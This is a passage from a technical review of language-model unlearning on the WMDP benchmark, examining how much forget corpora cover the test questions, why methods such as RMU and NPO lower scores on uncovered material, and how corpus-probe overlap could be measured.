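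Hu and colleagues also call 46.1% an upper bound on coverage, but the true figure could be higher because the search can't find answers made up of short words or answers that the corpus expresses with a synonym. For example, one sample question in the WMDP paper asks about a mutation in a virus, and each of its four options is a five-character code. The search would record no match for this question even if the corpus contained the paper it came from.

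To account for such misses, let $g$ be the share of matched questions that the corpus really covers and $m$ the share of unmatched questions that it covers. Then

$$C = 0.461\,g + 0.539\,m$$

The estimate of 9% assumes that $m$ is zero. With $g$ at 20%, a coverage of 10–15% requires $m$ to be between 1.5% and 11%, which is easily possible. The 10–15% range may therefore be right, but Hu and colleagues had no evidence about $m$ because they inspected no unmatched questions.

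They inspected no biology matches either. Words such as "protein" or "infection" can match by coincidence as easily as "address" can, so 92.9% is not an estimate of biology coverage. A stronger reason to expect high coverage is that the experts wrote the questions from papers in the corpus. There is no reason to assume that the cybersecurity rate of one in five, which would give a biology coverage of 19%, also applies to biology, because the cybersecurity corpus was built from a keyword search and the biology corpus from the questions' own sources.

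### Questions that test a skill

Two of the five inspected questions require the reader to work through code rather than recall a fact. One asks what a macro does, and the other asks for the output of a program. A competent programmer could answer both without having read the corpus, and memorising all of it wouldn't guarantee a correct answer.

Questions on function review (source code), packet dissection (network traffic) and assembly review (machine instructions) make up 881 of the 1,987 questions in the cybersecurity set, or 44%. Li and colleagues leave the count for assembly review blank in their breakdown by category, but subtracting the other categories from the total gives 283.

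The boundary between fact and skill questions isn't sharp. Reading network traffic requires knowing how protocols lay out their data, which a document could state. The question about the guard value requires both knowing what such values are for and reasoning about an unusual memory layout. But if the three categories reasonably represent the skill questions, and no document in the corpus works through the same code or traffic, coverage could not exceed 56%, however well the corpus covered facts. Covering 10–15% of the whole set would then mean covering 18–27% of the 1,106 questions outside those categories.

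Skill questions are also awkward to unlearn, because making a model fail at tracing a program would mean damaging its ability to read code, which most users want to keep. Li and colleagues treat general computer science as knowledge to preserve. They released a computing retain set, collected with search terms such as "operating systems", "computer architecture" and "systems programming", but didn't use it in their main experiments. Training on those texts would help protect the skills that these questions test.

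### How far coverage limits the drop in score

The coverage of a corpus limits how far a method can lower the score without spillover. Let $\Delta$ be the total drop in accuracy, $\Delta_c$ the drop on covered questions and $\Delta_u$ the drop on uncovered ones. Since the overall score is an average over all questions,

$$\Delta = C\,\Delta_c + (1 - C)\,\Delta_u$$

Without spillover, $\Delta_u$ is zero. If removal lowers accuracy on covered questions no further than chance, $\Delta_c$ is at most the starting accuracy on those questions minus 25 points. Zephyr 7B, the model that Hu and colleagues used, starts at 44.0% on the cybersecurity questions. If its starting accuracy on the covered questions is the same, it can drop by at most 19 points on them. With 10–15% of the questions covered, overall accuracy can then drop by at most 1.9 to 2.9 points.

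SHRED lowered accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. Under the same assumptions, the difference would have to come from uncovered questions, whose accuracy would have fallen by 0.2 to 3.4 points. That would be weak spillover, as expected from a method with good anchors.

However, the model probably doesn't answer covered questions at the average rate. Tracing programs is hard for a small language model, and covered questions are mostly factual. As an extreme case, suppose Zephyr only guesses on the 881 skill questions and gets 25% of them right. To average 44.0% overall, it must then score about 59% on the others:

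$$\frac{0.44 \times 1987 - 0.25 \times 881}{1106} \approx 0.59$$

Covered questions would now have 34 points to lose instead of 19, which changes the result.

| Coverage | Largest drop without spillover if covered questions start at 44% | Largest drop if they start at 59% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 points | 3.4 points |
| 15% | 2.9 points | 5.1 points |
| 33%, the top of the interval | 6.3 points | 11.3 points |

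With the higher starting point, a coverage of 10–15% allows a drop of 3.4 to 5.1 points, almost exactly what SHRED achieved. SHRED could therefore have removed all of the covered knowledge with no spillover, or it could equally have removed only part of it with some spillover.

SHRED's small drop fits Hu and colleagues' estimate of coverage, as they say, but it would also fit many other values. The total drop depends on the coverage and on the separate drops for covered and uncovered questions, so it can't determine all three. At 33% coverage, the same drop would mean that SHRED removed only part of what the corpus covers, while at 0.2%, nearly the whole drop would be spillover.

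Sampling error makes the comparison even less precise. If one answer in five changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right during unlearning, the 95% margin of error on the measured drop would be about two percentage points either way. Labelling each question as covered or uncovered and reporting accuracy separately for each group would be much more informative, and it would need no new runs.

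### Scores of other token-selecting methods

Biology and cybersecurity are worth comparing because their corpora probably differ so much in coverage. If coverage determines the effect of token-selecting methods, biology scores should fall further than cybersecurity scores.

Koh and colleagues tested their entropy-based method, ETW, on StableLM Zephyr 3B. It lowered biology accuracy by 16.5 points, from 53.0% to 36.5%, but cybersecurity accuracy by only 6 points, from 35.8% to 29.8%.

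But cybersecurity had much less to lose, because the model started only 11 points above chance there, compared with 28 in biology. A fairer measure is the share of the above-chance score that a method removes:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - 25}$$

By this measure, ETW removed 59% in biology and 56% in cybersecurity, so most of the apparent difference disappears. It also removed 49% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across dozens of academic subjects. To compare methods on equal terms, Koh and colleagues picked versions of each model that scored close to 35% on MMLU, down from 45%. With that much general damage, both WMDP scores would have fallen a long way whatever the corpora contained.

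Plain gradient ascent, with no token weighting, ended at the same cybersecurity score as ETW but 3.4 points higher in biology. ETW's token weighting therefore seems to have helped only in biology, where the corpus is likely to contain the answers, as expected if coverage matters. The other selection rules in the same test don't consistently follow this pattern. Selecting only named entities matched ETW in biology and did slightly better in cybersecurity, while two rules based on the model's confidence did worse than gradient ascent in both domains.

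Contrary to the prediction, Wu and Zhou's method, TokenUnlearn, removed a larger share in cybersecurity than in biology on both models they tested when it used NPO as its forgetting loss.

| Method and model | Cybersecurity | Biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETW on StableLM Zephyr 3B | 56% | 59% | 49% |
| Gradient ascent on StableLM Zephyr 3B | 56% | 47% | 49% |
| TokenUnlearn with NPO on Llama 2 7B | 101% | 80% | 3% |
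| TokenUnlearn with NPO on Qwen 3 8B | 99% | 69% | 11% |

Each figure is the share of the above-chance score that the method removed. The 101% means Llama 2 7B ended slightly below 25%.

General damage can't explain this result, because the MMLU scores held up well. Coverage of 10–15% can't explain it either. Llama 2 7B lost 21.5 points in cybersecurity. If it had initially answered covered questions at its average rate, they could account for at most 3.2 points of that loss, and if it had answered them all correctly, at most about 11. Either accuracy fell sharply on uncovered questions, or the corpus covers nearly every question on which the model did better than guessing.

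Token selection does not seem to be the reason for the low cybersecurity score, since the forgetting loss could produce nearly all of the drop without it. When Wu and Zhou applied NPO to all tokens, Llama 2 7B scored 25.5%, compared with 24.8% with selection. A score near 25% could mean that the model no longer knows the answers, or that it can no longer handle multiple-choice questions on the subject and, for example, chooses the same letter every time.

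Older methods that don't select tokens give equally mixed results. Li and colleagues tested SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on forget texts and agree with it on retain texts. In the first version of their results, SCRUB removed about half of the above-chance score in biology and a quarter in cybersecurity. They suggested that it may have performed poorly on WMDP because, as earlier work had found, it is weak when most of the relevant training samples are unavailable. But SSD, which weakens the parameters that matter most for the forget texts, removed a quarter in biology and half in cybersecurity. It also severely damaged the model's general knowledge.

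How the two domains rank therefore depends on the method as well as on coverage. SHRED would allow a better comparison because its effects stay closer to the tokens it selects, but Hu and colleagues ran it only on the cybersecurity questions, where it removed 16–26% of Zephyr's above-chance score. If low coverage limited the effect there, SHRED should remove a much larger share in biology, with a similar loss of general knowledge.

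## Why do some methods lower scores on questions the corpus does not cover?

SHRED removed 16–26% of Zephyr 7B's above-chance score in cybersecurity. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, removed more than 90% on the same model with documents from the same corpus. RMU is a representation-level method, meaning it disturbs the model's internal activations on forget texts instead of lowering the probability of chosen words.

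### How RMU works

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the token, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU works on one fairly early layer $\ell$, the seventh in Zephyr.

Before training, RMU makes a frozen copy of the model and draws a random vector $u$ of length 1, which stays the same for the whole run. For each forget text $x_f$ of $L_f$ tokens, it then measures how far the activations at layer $\ell$ are from a multiple of that vector:

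$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

The constant $c$ sets how long the target vector is. For each retain text, RMU measures how far the activations have moved from those of the frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

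RMU trains the model to minimize the forget loss plus $\alpha$ times the retain loss, with $\alpha$ set to 1,200 for Zephyr. It updates weights only in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it. To remove two domains, it alternates between them during training.

The direction of $u$ hardly matters. The first version of the method, CUT, used topic keywords to push activations towards those of a novice. Li and colleagues later found that its effect came from making the activations larger, so they replaced the novice direction with a random one and got the same performance. The later layers process the oversized activations poorly, and the model's answers degrade, often into gibberish.

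### Why the push reaches uncovered questions

The target $c\,u$ is the same for every token of every forget text. On the three beekeeping pages, RMU would push the activations for "varroa", "honey" and "of" towards the same point. The loss does not reward the model for distinguishing one fact from another, so the easiest way to lower it is for the model to respond to whatever the forget texts have in common.

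A toy model shows how strong this tendency can be. Suppose the layer receives one feature that is active for any text about beekeeping, and another feature for the particular subject of each page. Let $w_0$ be the part of the push that training attaches to the shared feature, and $w_i$ the part it attaches to page $i$'s own feature. Moving every page all the way to the target requires $w_0 + w_i = 1$ for each page. Many combinations satisfy this. In a linear model, gradient descent that starts from no change finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, which for $n$ pages is

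$$w_0 = \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With three pages, the shared feature carries 75% of the push. A question about the waggle dance activates only that feature, so the question gets 75% of the push even though no page mentions the dance. The share rises to 97% with 30 pages and 99.8% with 600.

The retain set can prevent this, but only if it contains texts that activate the shared feature. Holding the activations in place on an article about bee communication would force $w_0$ towards zero and shift the push to the page-specific features. Wikipedia articles on other subjects would not have this effect, and Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as their retain set. They also collected retain texts on biology and computing, but found that RMU worked better when the retain texts differed clearly from the forget texts. They suggest that similar texts would make the model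 relearn what it had lost.

Real networks aren't linear and their features are less tidy than the toy model's, so the percentages are only illustrative. Still, the toy model predicts that a small part of the corpus would work nearly as well as all of it.

### Unlearning with 5% of the corpus

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested this on Zephyr 7B. Following Li and colleagues, they used the first 600 documents in each domain as the full forget set. They then drew five random samples of 60 documents and five of 30, and trained longer on these smaller sets. With RMU, they made one pass over the 600 documents and twenty over the 30, so both runs processed about the same amount of text.

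| Forget texts given to RMU | Cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU after the cybersecurity run | Biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.5% | 58.5% | 64.7% |
| 600 documents | 26.4% | 57.9% | 30.5% |
| 60 random documents | 26.0% | 58.0% | 27.6% |
| 30 random documents | 26.7% | 57.9% | 28.0% |

Pal and colleagues call this a coreset effect. A coreset is a small subset that can stand in for a whole dataset. Choosing the documents by more elaborate methods, such as ranking them by gradient size, worked little or no better than choosing them at random. The models also appear to have reached similar solutions. When Pal and colleagues blended the weights of a 30-document model with those of the 600-document model, accuracy stayed about the same at every mixing ratio.

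In biology, accuracy fell at least as far with a 5% sample as with the full set, even though the sample contained only about 14% of the full set's technical terms. This is evidence against the explanation that the corpus is so repetitive that 30 documents contain most of its facts.

Pal and colleagues then ran RMU on keywords alone. They used a language model to pick out the words related to biology, chemistry and disease, and trained on only those words for 300 passes. The drop in biology accuracy was somewhat smaller than with full documents, but most of it remained. The equivalent for the beekeeping pages would be to train on "mite, brood, drone" instead of a sentence saying where the mite breeds. Such a string keeps related words together, so it may preserve some associations, but it no longer states a fact. When asked to continue an ordinary passage about ways of delivering vaccines,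 the model unlearned on keywords produced little except "were" and "and". The experiment covered only biology.

These results are hard to explain if RMU removes facts one by one. RMU lowered the cybersecurity score by 18 points, but at 15% coverage the covered questions could account for at most about 11 of them. The 600 documents may also cover fewer questions than the full corpus does. Hu and colleagues found their one genuine match in document 872, which would be outside the forget set if both teams kept the documents in the same order.

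MUSE provides a cleaner check because each question comes from a particular excerpt. A random 5% of the Harry Potter text should cover about 5% of the questions, or somewhat more because the books repeat material. Applying RMU to such samples lowered the average score on questions about the books from 58.3 to 19.4, below the 28.9 scored by a reference model that had never trained on the books. RMU therefore also suppressed answers to questions the samples did not cover. The score on material the model was supposed to keep fell too, from 67.0 to 54.6.

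Pal and colleagues suspect that the coreset effect arises because the forget documents are correlated, and that it would shrink if they were independent. That fits the toy model, in which a feature common to all the documents produces most of the effect.

### NPO, and how tightly a method confines its update

Spillover on this scale doesn't require a loss on activations. Negative preference optimization (NPO) works on the model's output probabilities, as SHRED does. It adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but treats the forget texts as rejected answers and leaves out the preferred ones. For a forget text $x$, its loss is

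$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\log r\big), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to the text, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta$ is a constant. Differentiating the loss shows that each step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by

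$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

This weight is 1 at the start, when the two models give the text the same probability, and shrinks as the text becomes less probable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it is 0.24 once the text's log-probability has fallen by 20, and 0.01 once it has fallen by 50. NPO therefore slows down where gradient ascent would keep going, but it has no set stopping point.

With the same 600 documents, NPO lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity accuracy from 44.5% to 31.8%, while its MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 56.8%. With random samples of 30 documents, cybersecurity accuracy averaged 32.8%, though it varied more between samples than it did with RMU.

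NPO can't cover more questions than the corpus does, so low coverage alone doesn't explain SHRED's small drop in scores. The methods differ in how tightly they confine their changes.

| Method | Where it pushes | What it holds in place | Share of above-chance cybersecurity score removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRED | Half the eligible tokens, each towards its own target | Predictions at the other half, in the same documents | 16–26% |
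| NPO | Every token, with a push that fades | Predictions on separate retain texts | 65% |
| RMU | Every token, towards one shared point | Activations on general Wikipedia text | 93% |

SHRED's anchors are inside the cybersecurity documents, so they act like the article on bee communication in the toy model and penalise any change that affects cybersecurity prose in general. The retain texts of the other two methods constrain such changes much less. Wu and Zhou's TokenUnlearn supports this explanation, since it has no such anchors and reduced Llama 2 7B's score to chance while targeting fewer tokens than SHRED. The location of the anchors may therefore matter more than the number of tokens targeted.

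The comparison is rough because different teams tuned these methods with different aims. Hu and colleagues lowered SHRED's cybersecurity score further by raising the learning rate, but its MMLU score then collapsed. Still, coverage seems to matter much less for NPO and RMU than for a tightly confined method like SHRED.

### Two readings of RMU's breadth

Li and colleagues present this breadth as a strength. Earlier work had shown that unlearning methods struggle without access to all the relevant training data, and they write that RMU overcomes this challenge.

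In earlier work, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues tampered with the training data of image classifiers, then told each unlearning method which images were altered for only some of them. In one test, they added a small white patch to 500 training images, 1% of the dataset, and gave them all the same wrong label. The classifier learned to give that label to images with the patch. Retraining without the identified images is normally the standard for successful unlearning, but here it made no difference until at least 80% of the altered images were identified, because the rest were enough to teach the same error.

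SSD, which weakens selected parameters, repaired the classifier with only 10% of the altered images identified, but lowered its accuracy on other images by about nine points. It failed completely in a second test, in which Goel and colleagues had swapped the labels on half the pictures of cats and dogs. They found that the patch's effect depended heavily on a few parameters, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many. A partial sample can therefore be enough if the behavior to be removed depends mainly on a few parameters.

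RMU lowered scores substantially with a partial sample, but it was judged by an easier standard. Goel and colleagues counted a repair as successful only if the classifier gave the right answer on images with the patch. One method they tested did badly because it makes the output on forget data random. On WMDP, random output scores 25%, which counts as perfect removal.

Hu and colleagues interpret the same breadth as damage. They think representation-level methods disrupt a model's reasoning about the whole domain, wherever its knowledge came from, and so harm its answers to questions the corpus "never taught". Both teams accept that RMU's effects extend beyond its corpus, but they disagree about whether those effects are limited to other dangerous knowledge or include anything that resembles cybersecurity or virology.

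### Scores in nearby subjects

Scores on harmless questions about related subjects can help decide between the two readings. If RMU's effect extends specifically to dangerous knowledge, these scores should change little. If RMU disrupts the domain, they should fall, most of all in the closest subjects. Li and colleagues measured several of these scores after using RMU to remove both biology and cybersecurity knowledge.

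| Test | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Virology (MMLU) | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College biology (MMLU) | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| Computer security (MMLU) | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College computer science (MMLU) | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
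| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |

After RMU, Zephyr lost nearly all of its above-chance score in introductory virology and half of it in computer security. It lost almost nothing in college computer science and only about five points in college biology. Its score on WMDP's chemistry questions, which are about chemical weapons and explosives, did not change. RMU's effect therefore depends on the subject of a question rather than on how dangerous the answer is.

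That supports Hu and colleagues' interpretation if "domain" means something as narrow as virology or computer security, because RMU did not damage knowledge of biology or computing in general. Some of the loss in virology may also have been intended, since the PubMed papers in the forget corpus contain plenty of ordinary virology. That explanation is weaker for computer security, where coverage is probably low. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "unlearns too much" there, and attribute this to the general retain set, which contains no information about where hazardous knowledge ends.

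This can also happen in a domain with no hazardous knowledge. When Li and colleagues used RMU with law textbooks to remove two legal subjects in MMLU, accuracy on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. Accuracy on jurisprudence, which they had meant to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics did much less harm to the related subject of econometrics, where accuracy fell from 45.6% to 41.2%.

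Other studies also find that unlearning damages a text more when the model represents it similarly to the forgotten text. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves this for gradient ascent in linear regression, where the excess error relative to retraining is concentrated on examples whose representations align with that of the forgotten example. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that in language models, the retained examples closest to the forget set in the model's representations were damaged most.

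RMU isn't necessarily worse than other methods in this respect. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares three methods at the same level of forgetting, on models that differ in how entangled they are, meaning how much their representations of different knowledge overlap. With WGA, a weighted form of gradient ascent, the damage to adjacent knowledge was about four times as large in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones. RMU did by far the least damage of the three, and entanglement had no clear effect on how much damage it did. So although RMU's losses on virology are large in absolute terms, another method that forgot as much might have lost more.

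### Losses that general tests miss

A stable MMLU score is weak evidence that unlearning has spared knowledge close to its target. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Zephyr's overall MMLU score fell by only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and only 266 of them are on virology or computer security, so even the steep losses in those two subjects lower the total by less than half a point.

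Standard exam questions can miss the damage even when they are limited to the unlearned subject. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), applying RMU to biology lowered accuracy by about 1% on MMLU and 3% on MMLU's school and college biology questions, but by 51% on harmless questions written to be close to the hazardous material.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for such losses with open-ended questions. They tested the version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU and released. To find harmless questions near the target, they took keywords from 200 documents in the biology corpus and had a language model write questions around them. They discarded invalid questions and any that the documents could help to answer, leaving 105 of 1,000. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average fell from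 7.8 before unlearning to 4.5 after, and 45.7% of the answers got the lowest grade, which usually means an incomplete answer or gibberish.

Because of that filter, these questions were close to uncovered probes, so the result is direct evidence of spillover. It isn't conclusive, since the filter checked only the 200 sampled documents and RMU may have trained on others that contained the answers.

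Ko and colleagues also report that 98.7% of the answers in another set got the lowest grade. They built that set by training a second model to search for valid questions that the unlearned model would fail, and they kept only its successes. The result shows that many such questions exist, including one about how virology relates to other sciences, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would ask one.

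NPO also damaged some answers it was not meant to remove. After Ko and colleagues used it to remove 50 harmful answers from a different model, 31.7% of the answers to nearby harmless questions got the lowest grade, while the MMLU score stayed at about 53.5%.

They then tried to repair a model unlearned with LLMU, a method that combines gradient ascent with training on mismatched answers. Training the damaged model to match the original on the harmless questions it had failed raised the average grade on nearby questions from 3.5 to 7.2, almost its starting level. It also brought back the harmful content, which a classifier found in 90% of the answers to harmful prompts, up from none. A different version of the repair kept that figure to 10%, but a new search soon found other harmless questions that the model failed. Adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning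 did not solve the problem either. After each of three rounds, the search found new questions, and at least 87% of the model's answers to them got the lowest grade.

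## How can the overlap between a corpus and its probes be measured?

Measuring coverage means deciding, for each probe, whether the corpus covers it. Nobody can manually search eight million tokens of security documents for each of 1,987 questions, so every practical measure relies on a proxy that a computer can check. The measures that need the least compute count shared words. Others need more compute because they compare meanings, have a language model read the likeliest passages, or train a model on the corpus to see what the model learns from it.

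### Keyword match

Hu and colleagues' word search on WMDP is the simplest measure. If $W(a)$ is the set of long words in a probe's correct answer $a$, and $V$ is the set of all words in the forget corpus, the probe counts as covered when the two sets share a word:

$$W(a) \cap V \neq \varnothing$$

One of the five questions that Hu and colleagues inspected asks for the first step in setting up the OneDrive listener in Empire, a tool that security teams use to simulate attacks. The correct option is to type "uselistener onedrive". The search keeps both words but drops "Empire" because it has only six letters. Document 872 contains "uselistener" in its instructions for a different listener, which uses ordinary web traffic, so the question counts as a match.

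False positives come mostly from common words, and two simple repairs would remove many of them. The search could accept only whole words, and it could ignore any word that also appears in a wrong option, since that word can't distinguish the right answer. The second repair would remove three of the four spurious matches ("address", "checksum" and "downloads", the last of which opens three of the four options in its question) and keep "uselistener". The match on "special" would probably remain after both repairs, since the plain word is almost certain to occur in so large a corpus. Both repairs are proposals, and five questions are too few to show how well they would work on the rest.

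Neither repair helps with false negatives, such as answers that contain no long word or that the corpus expresses with a synonym. The second adds to them, because it leaves the question about "address" with no keyword. A careful researcher would report a question with no keyword as unmeasured rather than uncovered.

### N-gram overlap

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. Longer n-grams give fewer false positives because two texts are less likely to share them by coincidence.

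Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, used n-grams to compare WMDP's forget texts with its retain texts. For a retain text $x$ of $k$ tokens, the score is

$$\text{overlap}_n(x) = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\,\frac{1}{k-n+1}\sum_{d \in D_f}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k-n+1}\mathbb{I}\big[x_{i:i+n-1} \in d\big]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the run of $n$ tokens starting at position $i$ occurs in the forget document $d$, and 0 otherwise. The paper prints the outer sum over retain texts, but dividing by the number of forget documents makes sense only if the sum runs over those documents.

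Dang and colleagues measured the overlap between WMDP's forget and retain sets to explain why unlearning had almost stopped working when they replaced Wikipedia with WMDP's own retain texts. They were using Adaptive RMU, a variant of RMU that sets the length of the target vector from each text's original activations. At layer 7, it lowered Zephyr 7B's biology accuracy from 63.7% to 23.7% with Wikipedia as the retain set, but only to 62.6% with the WMDP retain sets. In samples of 1,000 documents from each set, the average overlap in biology was 20.8% for single tokens and 5.5% for pairs of tokens. In cybersecurity, it was 27.5% for single tokens and 12.3% for pairs. They suggest that forget and retain texts are harder to treat differently when they overlap.

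Their results don't fit that explanation well. Cybersecurity has the higher overlap, so it should have been harder to unlearn than biology. But in the same run at layer 7, cybersecurity accuracy fell from 43.5% to 33.3%, losing more than half of its margin above chance, while biology accuracy barely changed.

Using n-grams to measure coverage would need two changes, both of them proposals. Each probe has to become a statement that combines the question with its correct answer. The average over documents also has to become a maximum, because a single document is enough to cover a probe:

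$$\text{match}_n(p) = \max_{d \in D_f}\;\frac{1}{k-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-n+1}\mathbb{I}\big[p_{i:i+n-1} \in d\big]$$

If the overlap score is averaged over documents, a fact that appears word for word in just one of 1,000 documents would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the score.

Even with these changes, the measure depends more on shared phrasing than on shared facts. If the beekeeping corpus contains the sentence "Honey with more than about 20% water ferments," a true paraphrase scores lower than a false statement that copies the phrasing.

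| Statement | Single words found on page 3 | Word pairs found on page 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Honey ferments above 20% water (true) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Honey with more than about 30% water ferments (false) | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 |

Rewording the forget corpus also has little effect on some unlearning methods. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, altered the WMDP forget texts before using RMU and NPO on Zephyr 7B. Both methods worked about as well when a language model had paraphrased every text. They also still worked with up to about 30% of the tokens randomly masked, although masking 30% leaves only 49% of token pairs and 17% of five-token runs intact. Forget corpora with very different n-gram scores can therefore have similar effects.

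Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods respond to the meaning of the forget text rather than its wording. For RMU, the topic alone may be enough, since Pal and colleagues got most of its effect in biology using only keywords. N-gram overlap therefore poorly predicts what these methods will remove.

### Embedding measures

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The model that produces it, called an encoder, is trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A paraphrase therefore scores high even if it shares few words with the original.

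Xu and colleagues use embeddings to rate forget corpora for relevance and diversity. To measure relevance, they embed 1,000 samples from a corpus and average the embeddings nearest to that of the domain's name. They then use t-SNE to plot this average and the domain name in two dimensions, and measure the distance between them. A smaller distance means a more relevant corpus.

For diversity, they use a score called remote-clique, which is higher when the texts differ more in meaning. Their BiForget system uses a measure of the same kind to decide when to stop producing text. It averages the cosine distance over all pairs of the $n$ texts generated so far, where $h(x)$ is the embedding of text $x$:

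$$\text{Dist} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h(x_i), h(x_j)\big)\Big)$$

Of the five cybersecurity corpora compared, the official WMDP corpus was by far the most relevant, with a distance of 9.00 against 49.37 for the next best. Its diversity was the second lowest, at 0.169, and the highest was 0.324. The corpus is on topic but narrow, and a corpus can be on topic without covering most of the probes. For example, three pages only about the varroa mite would be highly relevant to beekeeping but would cover only two of the ten beekeeping questions.

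The map distances exaggerate the official corpus's lead because t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together, not to preserve distances. In the original embedding space, the official corpus has a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the domain, and the next-best corpus has 0.76. The map distance is also uncertain, since another part of the same paper gives it as 11.28.

Diversity is no better as a measure of coverage. The official biology corpus has a diversity of only 0.137 and a cosine similarity to its domain of 0.52, both worse than the cybersecurity corpus's scores. Its coverage is probably much higher, though, because it includes papers that the experts used to write the WMDP questions. Neither measure reflects this because neither is calculated using the probes.

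An embedding measure of coverage has to start from the probe. One proposal is to cut the corpus into passages and find the passage $c$ most similar to each probe $p$:

$$s(p) = \max_{c}\;\cos\big(h(p), h(c)\big)$$

A probe then counts as covered if $s(p)$ is above a threshold, chosen with the help of some hand-labelled examples.

The passage in document 872 would probably score high for the Empire question because it describes a similar task with the same tool. But it would probably score almost as high if the question had asked for the last step instead of the first. The typical false positive covers the right subject but leaves out the answer. For example, page 1 could match the beekeeping question about how long a queen takes to develop without giving the development time.

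False negatives are likely when passages are long. Suppose a passage has ten sentences on unrelated topics, one of which answers the question exactly, and the encoder averages their embeddings. The similarity between the question and the passage is then only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. WMDP's cybersecurity documents are about 8,000 tokens long, so they need cutting into much shorter pieces before comparison.

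### Retrieve-then-judge

Embeddings are better for finding passages that might contain an answer than for determining whether they do. Retrieve-then-judge uses embeddings only for the search, then uses a language model to check whether the retrieved passages contain the answer.

Kim and colleagues used this procedure to check automatically generated forget sets against a known list of facts, the 400 question-answer pairs about 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors. For each known pair, an embedding model retrieved the three most similar generated pairs about the same author. GPT-4o then decided whether any of the three made the same factual claim. Both the attribute (such as place of birth) and its value (such as Dhaka) had to match. The share of known facts that find a match, which Kim and colleagues call "recall", is the same as coverage, with the known facts as probes and the generated set as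 the corpus.

This measure can reveal differences between sets that their sizes don't show. One generated set of 4,000 pairs had a recall of 15.8%, while another of 300 pairs had a recall of 37.8%.

Kim and colleagues tested the judge by comparing the 400 known pairs with themselves. It scored 98.3%, so it failed to match about seven pairs with identical copies. This is the easiest test for missed matches, and it doesn't measure how often the judge accepts false matches. They also checked the misses by hand and found that the judge had applied the rule correctly, but false matches wouldn't appear among the misses.

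They regard their recall figures as conservative because a TOFU answer can contain several facts. In more than half of the misses, the generated set contained at least one part of the answer. In one example, a TOFU pair gives Rajeev Majumdar's full name and his birthplace, Dhaka in Bangladesh. The generated set had separate questions with the answers "Dhaka" and "Bangladesh", but the judge gave no credit. The judge may have been right, because the generated questions ask where Majumdar is located and which country is associated with him, and neither answer establishes where he was born.

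One proposal is to apply the procedure to a domain corpus. The search would retrieve passages from the whole corpus, and the judge would read them along with the question and its correct answer. For questions with several parts, the judge should look for each part separately, so that two passages can together cover a question.

The judge also needs more than a yes-or-no verdict, because definitions of coverage differ. Kim and colleagues' strict rule leaves the Empire question uncovered, but Hu and colleagues counted it as a genuine match. If the judge chooses between "stated", "implied" and "absent", researchers can report coverage both with and without the implied answers, and readers can see how much the result depends on the definition.

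The judge can answer many of the questions without the passage, so it may label an answer "stated" when the passage doesn't contain it. These false positives would be easier to spot if the judge had to quote the sentence it relies on. Researchers could also run a control in which they present a wrong option as the correct answer. Most "stated" verdicts in this control would be mistakes.

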